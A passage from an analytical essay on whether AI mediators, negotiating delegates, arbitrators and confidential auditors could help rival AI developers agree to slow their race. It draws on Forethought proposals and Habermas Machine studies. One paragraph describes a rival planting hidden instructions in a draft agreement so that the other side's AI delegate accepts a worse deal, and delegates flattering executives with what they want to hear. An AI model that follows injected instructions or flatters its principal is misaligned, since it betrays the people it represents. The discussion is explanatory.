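The comparison is weaker for the things inspectors would count. A warhead has one purpose, but the same chip can forecast the weather, answer customers or train a dangerous model, so an inspector has to know what it is calculating. A thief can copy a model's weights without removing anything, while a stolen warhead leaves a gap in the count. The computing needed for a given AI capability also falls sharply every few years, unlike the amount of plutonium in a bomb.

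Nuclear inspectors have had decades to improve their methods, but governments have paid close attention to advanced AI only since about 2023. An early AI agreement would therefore probably have to rely on chip registers, inspectors and whistleblowers while engineers tested devices that expose less secret information. The parties would then have to accept the loss of secrecy that inspections bring.

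## AI tools for reaching agreements, and whether they can come in time

Inspectors and chip registers are useful only after rivals have agreed on what to limit. Each developer knows roughly how long a delay it could accept but has good reasons not to tell the others. Forethought thinks AI could help rivals reach an agreement by finding terms that people would miss and by handling secrets that rivals would never show each other.

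### Forethought's proposals

In 2025, Forethought's list of tools worth building early included automated negotiation and AI that checks whether countries are keeping a treaty. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) describes how such tools might work.

Facilitation is the simplest use of AI for reaching agreements. An AI system would privately interview three to 300 people, map where they agree and disagree, and propose a next step. The participants would approve the proposal or object, and the system would revise it to address objections. Developers could use such a system to decide which dangers a shared safety test should cover.

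Negotiation needs two kinds of AI: delegates and a neutral mediator. Each party has a delegate, an AI agent that bargains for its principal (the person or organisation it acts for). The delegate reads documents, asks what the principal wants, and asks again when an important choice is unclear. The mediator hears from each delegate in private and looks for terms that both principals would accept, without revealing either side's secrets. When the principal is a company, its chief executive, investors and safety staff may want different things, so somebody has to decide whose wishes the delegate follows.

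AI could also settle disputes. Suppose two laboratories agree to pause work on models above a certain capability level, then disagree about whether a new model exceeds that level. An AI arbitrator would read the agreement, take evidence from each laboratory and explain its decision, and either side could pay more for a human review. Cheap arbitration would make more agreements worth signing, provided courts enforced the decisions.

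In confidential monitoring, two rivals agree on a list of questions and hire an AI auditor to answer them. The auditor reads one company's internal records and reports its answers to both, along with whether it had enough access and whether anyone tried to mislead it. It then deletes its copy of the records, so that it doesn't retain trade secrets that a human inspector from a rival country would remember. Forethought considers this technically difficult, because the auditor would have to be extremely reliable and able to recognise counterfeit records.

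The last proposal, "charter tech", is software that predicts how a set of rules would work in practice. It would list who has the power to do what, then simulate people with different goals to see how they might abuse the rules. It might find that OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a careful rival gives nobody the job of deciding which rivals are careful, or that a developer could avoid Amodei's proposed waiting period by making several small improvements. People can find both problems without AI, so the main benefit would be checking many more rules before anyone adopts them.

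### A private offer between two laboratories

Suppose laboratories A and B would each delay their next large training run if the other did too. A would accept a joint delay of 8 to 14 weeks, because it thinks a shorter one would be pointless and a longer one would harm it too much. B would accept 4 to 10 weeks. Neither wants to reveal its limits, because the other could use them to bargain harder or to guess how close its rival is to a new model.

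They could use an AI mediator in four steps:

1. Both laboratories check the mediator's code and instructions. They agree that if their ranges overlap, the delay will be the midpoint of the overlap.
2. Each laboratory encrypts its range so that only the mediator can read it.
3. The mediator compares the ranges. They overlap between 8 and 10 weeks, so it announces that a deal exists and that the delay is 9 weeks.
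4. The mediator deletes both submissions.

If B could accept no more than 6 weeks, the mediator would announce only that there was no deal. A would not learn whether B had wanted a shorter delay or a longer one.

A simple program could compare two ranges, but a language model becomes useful when the conditions are harder to express as numbers. For example, B might accept 12 weeks if safety research were exempt and Google joined. The mediator could look for a compromise that neither laboratory had suggested.

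The secrecy is weaker if a laboratory can try repeatedly. If A knew that B's upper limit was one of 16 numbers of weeks, A could find it with four well-chosen offers, because each answer would rule out half of the remaining possibilities. The laboratories could prevent this by allowing only one attempt or making every "yes" binding.

B also has a reason to lie. If it claims its upper limit is 8 weeks, the ranges overlap only at 8 and B gets a shorter delay. If it claims 7, there is no deal, even though both laboratories would have accepted 8, 9 or 10 weeks. Forethought acknowledges that no mediator can remove this temptation completely without giving up many good deals.

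The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, a result in economics, makes the problem precise for a buyer and a seller. Suppose the highest price the buyer would pay and the lowest the seller would accept are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Among rules that give both sides a reason to be honest without outside money, the best one allows a sale only if the buyer's figure exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. This rule blocks 44 per cent of the deals that would benefit both sides, but those are the least valuable ones, so it still achieves 84 per cent of the total possible gain.

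That is encouraging for ordinary business, but less so for AI. A delay that is barely worthwhile for two laboratories could greatly benefit everyone else, because the laboratories don't take into account most of the harm a catastrophe would cause.

The mediator can get the laboratories to sign an agreement, but they still have to keep it. In an assurance game, an offer that takes effect only if both make it removes much of each laboratory's fear of slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, both would also make the offer, but each could then do better by cheating while the other kept its word, and only verification and penalties can prevent such cheating.

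### The Habermas Machine

The best evidence that AI can mediate comes from politics. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought people could reach agreement by reasoning together under the right conditions.

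Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without ever speaking to each other. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, and a language model drafted many group statements from these opinions. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system used the predictions to hold a simulated election. Participants then ranked the leading statements themselves and criticised the winner, and the system wrote a new set.

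Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and making one member of each group the mediator. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers accounted for length. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for popular statements, but they were not professionals.

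The process also brought people closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points. In one set of groups, the share in complete agreement rose from 23 to 39 per cent. People who only read each other's opinions did not move closer together. Views also converged when the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that private mediation may matter more than whether the mediator is an AI.

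Minorities made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statement and 36 per cent in the revised one. But people still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

In three weekly online sessions, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population took part. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions, though the evidence was marginal for three of those five. For example, support for making asylum policy easier rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change. The system did not check facts, so a group that started with false beliefs could have agreed on a false statement.

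### Larger groups, and people who refuse

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to include many more people. A thousand residents could start at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. Participants could inspect the statement at every stage, which would be easier than checking a summary of a thousand opinions. This design still needs testing, and a statement that a thousand people can accept may have little substance.

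They also think private mediation may not build the trust and empathy that people develop face to face. Rivals who must carry out an agreement over several years might need that trust more than careful wording.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system designed to produce consensus conflicts with Habermas's theory, in which people should be free to reason without being steered towards agreement. This objection matters more for a public consultation, where someone has to choose what the system will optimise, than for two laboratories that want a contract.

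People may also refuse to take part. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a separate study found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was running it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If the people most worried about AI stay away, the rest will agree more easily, but their agreement will represent fewer people.

### Polis and Taiwan

Polis is an older tool that works without a language model. People write short statements and vote on each other's, and the software groups together people who vote alike. It then highlights statements with support across the groups. Suppose one group has 70 people and another has 30. A statement backed by all 70 and none of the 30 has 70 per cent support. Another backed by 45 of the first group and 20 of the second has only 65 per cent, but about two-thirds of each group support it, so it is a better basis for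 compromise.

Taiwan's best-known use of Polis was a 2015 consultation about Uber, run by a public participation project called vTaiwan. Supporters and opponents of the company found common ground on subjects such as insurance and passenger safety, and the government drew on the results when it wrote new rules. The consultation worked partly because the government could turn the results into law. Rival AI developers have no such authority above them unless a legislature creates one.

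*Habermolt* (2026) notes that Polis and the Habermas Machine are both limited by the need for participants to read, write and return as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate for people, much like Forethought's delegates. This saves time, but people can no longer be sure that an agreement reflects what they would have said themselves.

### From citizens to rivals

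The people in these consultations were not negotiating over their own companies or armies.

| | Citizens in the 2024 study | Rival developers or states |
|---|---|---|
| What they agree on | The wording of a statement | Limits on their own conduct |
| Cost of agreeing | Almost nothing | Possibly months of progress |
| Reason to lie | Little | Strong, because secrets affect the terms |
| After the agreement | Nothing to enforce | Each may gain by cheating |
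| Who runs the AI | Researchers with no direct interest in the outcome | Possibly one of the parties |

The results are most relevant to disagreements about the danger. A company that thinks the danger is small may race even if its rival would hold back, so a mediator that helped two companies understand why their estimates differ could make an agreement possible. But the mediator would have to make their estimates more accurate as well as more similar, and the Habermas Machine was not designed to do that.

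Evidence about AI delegates in a race is less reassuring. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, which involved no negotiation, language models took far more risks when the prompt described a bold executive. A delegate that follows its principal's attitude this closely may represent the principal faithfully, but it won't restrain a reckless company. A delegate that misjudges the payoffs, as one model in that study often did, could also accept a bad deal. Forethought says people can already experiment with AI negotiators, but expects them to outperform human negotiators only in the future. High-stakes negotiations also need stronger security than exists today.

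### Who controls the mediator

Google DeepMind, one of the competing developers, built the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator. If it offered the system to OpenAI and Anthropic for a negotiation about training limits, both would have reason to wonder whether its proposals favoured Google. Any bias could be unintentional and too small to detect in a single proposal. In an exchange with a reader, Forethought conceded that distrust of the models may hold back some uses.

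Rivals could use several mediators from different developers and accept only terms that most of them recommend. If each of three mediators has an independent 10 per cent chance of favouring the same party, the chance that at least two do so is about 3 per cent. If all three are copies of one model, they will probably have the same bias, and the chance stays close to 10 per cent. Models from different developers may also have similar faults, because they learn from much of the same data.

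A rival could also manipulate a delegate directly through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document for an AI system to follow when it reads the text. For example, a company could use a draft agreement to instruct the other company's delegate to accept a worse deal. A delegate can also fail without an attack, by telling its principal what the principal wants to hear. If it agrees with an executive who wrongly believes that his company is about to win, he might reject a deal that he badly needs.

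The same tools would help people with harmful aims. If laboratories can agree privately to pause, they can also agree privately to raise prices, which is one reason antitrust law limits such talks. An offer that takes effect only if enough people join would also suit officers planning a coup, since each may be willing to take part only if the others do. At present, officers find it hard even to ask one another because they fear that someone will report the plot.

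Forethought also warns that a group that can bind itself to carry out a threat may use that power for extortion, and that rivals might then race to make threats first. Another danger it identifies is that people could bind themselves permanently to a bad choice before they understand it.

### Whether some designs favour defence

Forethought calls its proposals "defense-favoured" because it wants to build only the versions that help protect society more than they help attackers. It gives three reasons to continue despite the dangers:

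- Better coordination may be close to necessary for developing AGI safely, and it would also help people to organise against cartels and coups.
- Somebody will probably build these tools anyway, so careful people should influence the designs early.
- Some uses have little potential for harm, such as open facilitation and charter tools that everyone can use.

The second reason resembles Mechanize's argument that full automation is inevitable. Forethought draws a more modest conclusion, because it hopes to change which tools are built first and how they are designed, not whether they are built. But if the market will soon build a tool anyway, starting early gains only a little time.

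The third reason is the strongest, though it applies least to a race between AI developers. Open facilitation is relatively safe because outsiders can see what people are planning. But two laboratories that won't reveal their limits need a confidential mediator, so the designs that would help them most are among the easiest to abuse.

A compromise would keep the offers secret but publish any resulting agreement. A regulator could also approve the list of subjects in advance and keep a record of who used the mediator. These rules would protect the public against a hidden agreement on prices. They would do much less against people who secretly ran their own copy of the software.

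Access to these tools may also be unequal. Running many delegates takes a lot of computing power, so rich companies may get good ones before governments and the public do. If five AI companies could coordinate much better than the officials who regulate them, the tools would favour the companies even if each tool worked as intended. Forethought acknowledges that it has not seen a convincing analysis of which designs are best, and says the overall balance is still an open question. The designs are meant to be "defence-favoured", but nobody has yet shown that they are.

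### Building protective technology first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term differential technological development for speeding up technologies that reduce danger and slowing down those that add to it. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related approach called d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin wanted faster progress on technologies that protect people without giving one central authority control.

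Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) presents its plan as a version of both ideas that focuses on helpful uses of AI. It gives two reasons for speeding up good technology rather than slowing down bad technology. The first is that one group can build a useful tool without anyone's permission, while a slowdown fails if others do the work instead. The second is that building tools provokes less opposition, because people with very different views about AI can support it.

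A few months could matter if they change which technology comes first. Suppose a dangerous capability is due in 15 months and a tool for monitoring it in 17. If extra work brings the tool forward by four months, it will arrive two months before the capability. If that work also brings the capability forward by one month, the tool will still arrive one month before it. But if rivals then take six months to adopt the tool, they will start using it five months after the capability arrives.

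The second part of that example is a common objection, that progress on helpful AI also speeds up dangerous AI. Forethought thinks this effect is small for negotiation tools, which are peripheral to AI research. The tools might attract investment by adding to excitement about AI, but could also draw talented people away from work on more capable models. The objection is stronger for tools that automate safety research, because much of that software could also automate capability research.

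The objection also applies more strongly to developers who wait for better models instead of building tools with current ones. The general abilities that would make an AI a better mediator, such as planning and understanding what people want, would also make it a better researcher. The models that can mediate well enough to stop the race may therefore be the same ones that make it most dangerous.

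Early work on these tools could also become redundant. Companies will pay for software that negotiates ordinary contracts, and better AI may soon make today's tools easy to reproduce. Forethought therefore recommends concentrating on areas that the market neglects or that AI will automate slowly. Diplomacy and confidential monitoring are examples, since they benefit many people who would not pay for them.

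### Three meanings of winning

To say that coordination technology could "win" the race against labour-replacing or careless AI can mean three different things:

1. The tools exist before anyone urgently needs them.
2. The rivals adopt them.
3. The tools change what the rivals do.

The tools will succeed only if they are ready, rivals adopt them, and adoption changes the rivals' conduct. Suppose, for illustration, that the tools had an 80 per cent chance of being ready, that rivals would then have a 40 per cent chance of adopting them, and that adoption would have a 50 per cent chance of changing their conduct. The overall chance of success would be 16 per cent. Even if a working prototype made it certain that the tools would be ready, the overall chance would rise only to 20 per cent.

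Facilitation tools are largely ready, since they already exist and current language models are much more capable than the one behind the Habermas Machine. Confidential monitoring is not ready, because the versions that would matter to rival states need to be more reliable than anyone has managed to make them.

Winning in the second sense requires some of the goodwill that the tools are supposed to create. A company has to trust the mediator, share its real limits and accept that the answer might be a delay that hurts its business, and a company that wants to win no matter what will refuse.

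This objection still allows for companies that would slow down if others did. The mediator would be most useful to these companies, which have enough goodwill to make an offer privately but not enough trust to make one publicly. Companies could also practise on smaller matters, such as sharing reports of security flaws, before using the system for larger ones. Forethought suggests starting with negotiations as minor as the temperature of an office.

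One company's refusal can still prevent an agreement in the third sense. Two companies may use the mediator honestly and find that neither will slow down unless a third does, and the third may refuse even to submit an offer. An AI mediator could then search for an agreement among fewer companies. Five companies can form 26 groups of two or more, and nine can form 502. The mediator could check every group for terms its members would accept, which human negotiators would rarely have time to do. But if the most reckless company refuses to slow down, and the others will slow down only if it does, the search will not find a deal.

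In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox presented in 2026, the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a way around a Chinese refusal, in which the United States regulates its own companies first and then invites China to match the rules. He argued that this would slow China too, because much of its progress builds on American work. If he is right, the first country to slow down loses less than it does in the simple games, and the invitation is easier to make. The argument weakens as Chinese developers make more discoveries of their own.

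### The timetable

OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 15 months after December 2026. According to IFP, the employees who called for tools to pace AI also thought the leading companies were close to building one. Kokotajlo forecasts that the US president will decide on a slowdown agreement in 2028 or 2029. OpenAI's target could slip and Kokotajlo's forecast could be wrong by years, but together they give some idea of how much time there may be.

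Forethought ranks its tools by how achievable they are but gives no dates. The table adds Scher and Thiergart's estimates for verification, which assume an urgent effort by governments. The table assumes this effort begins in January 2027.

| Time | Tools or event |
|---|---|
| Now | AI facilitation, and AI negotiation where little is at stake |
| By January 2028 | Chip register and whistleblower programmes |
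| March 2028 | OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher |
| 2028 or 2029 | Kokotajlo's decision about a slowdown agreement |
| January 2028 to January 2033 | Neutral data centre for confidential checks |
| January 2029 to January 2032 | Tamper-resistant devices beside AI chips |

The easier tools could therefore be ready in time for a decision in 2028, but the most secure forms of verification will probably come too late. An early agreement would have to use AI to help find terms and human inspectors to check that the parties keep them.

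AI may shorten some of these times by writing the software and helping to design the hardware. It will do less to speed up the parts that depend on people. A mediator has to earn a reputation for fairness, a court has to enforce its first contested decision, and diplomats have to persuade their own governments. Forethought argues for starting early because trust and legal recognition take time. It also proposes that the companies assign a share of their automated researchers to these tools, but then the companies in the race would decide how much effort goes into slowing it.

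Faster AI could also make an agreement harder to write. In a November 2026 essay published by Forethought, James Tillman argues that some models now keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they used on any task in training. A safety test with a normal amount of computing power could miss what a model can do with a thousand times as much. An agreement that relies on such tests would have to specify how much computing power the testers use, and might also have to limit how much the developer can use afterwards.

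Governments have plans that could help with the timing but would also continue the race. Import AI (2026) lists seven categories of policy ideas for managing AI that does AI research, including accelerating verification technology, making society more resilient, and extending the United States' lead over its rivals. A longer lead would give the United States more time to prepare, but China might see the policy as an attempt to negotiate from a stronger position and become less willing to use a shared mediator.

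Even a successful agreement might do little to keep human labour necessary. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Kokotajlo's team, the United States and China reach a verified deal, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the economy still roughly doubles every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.
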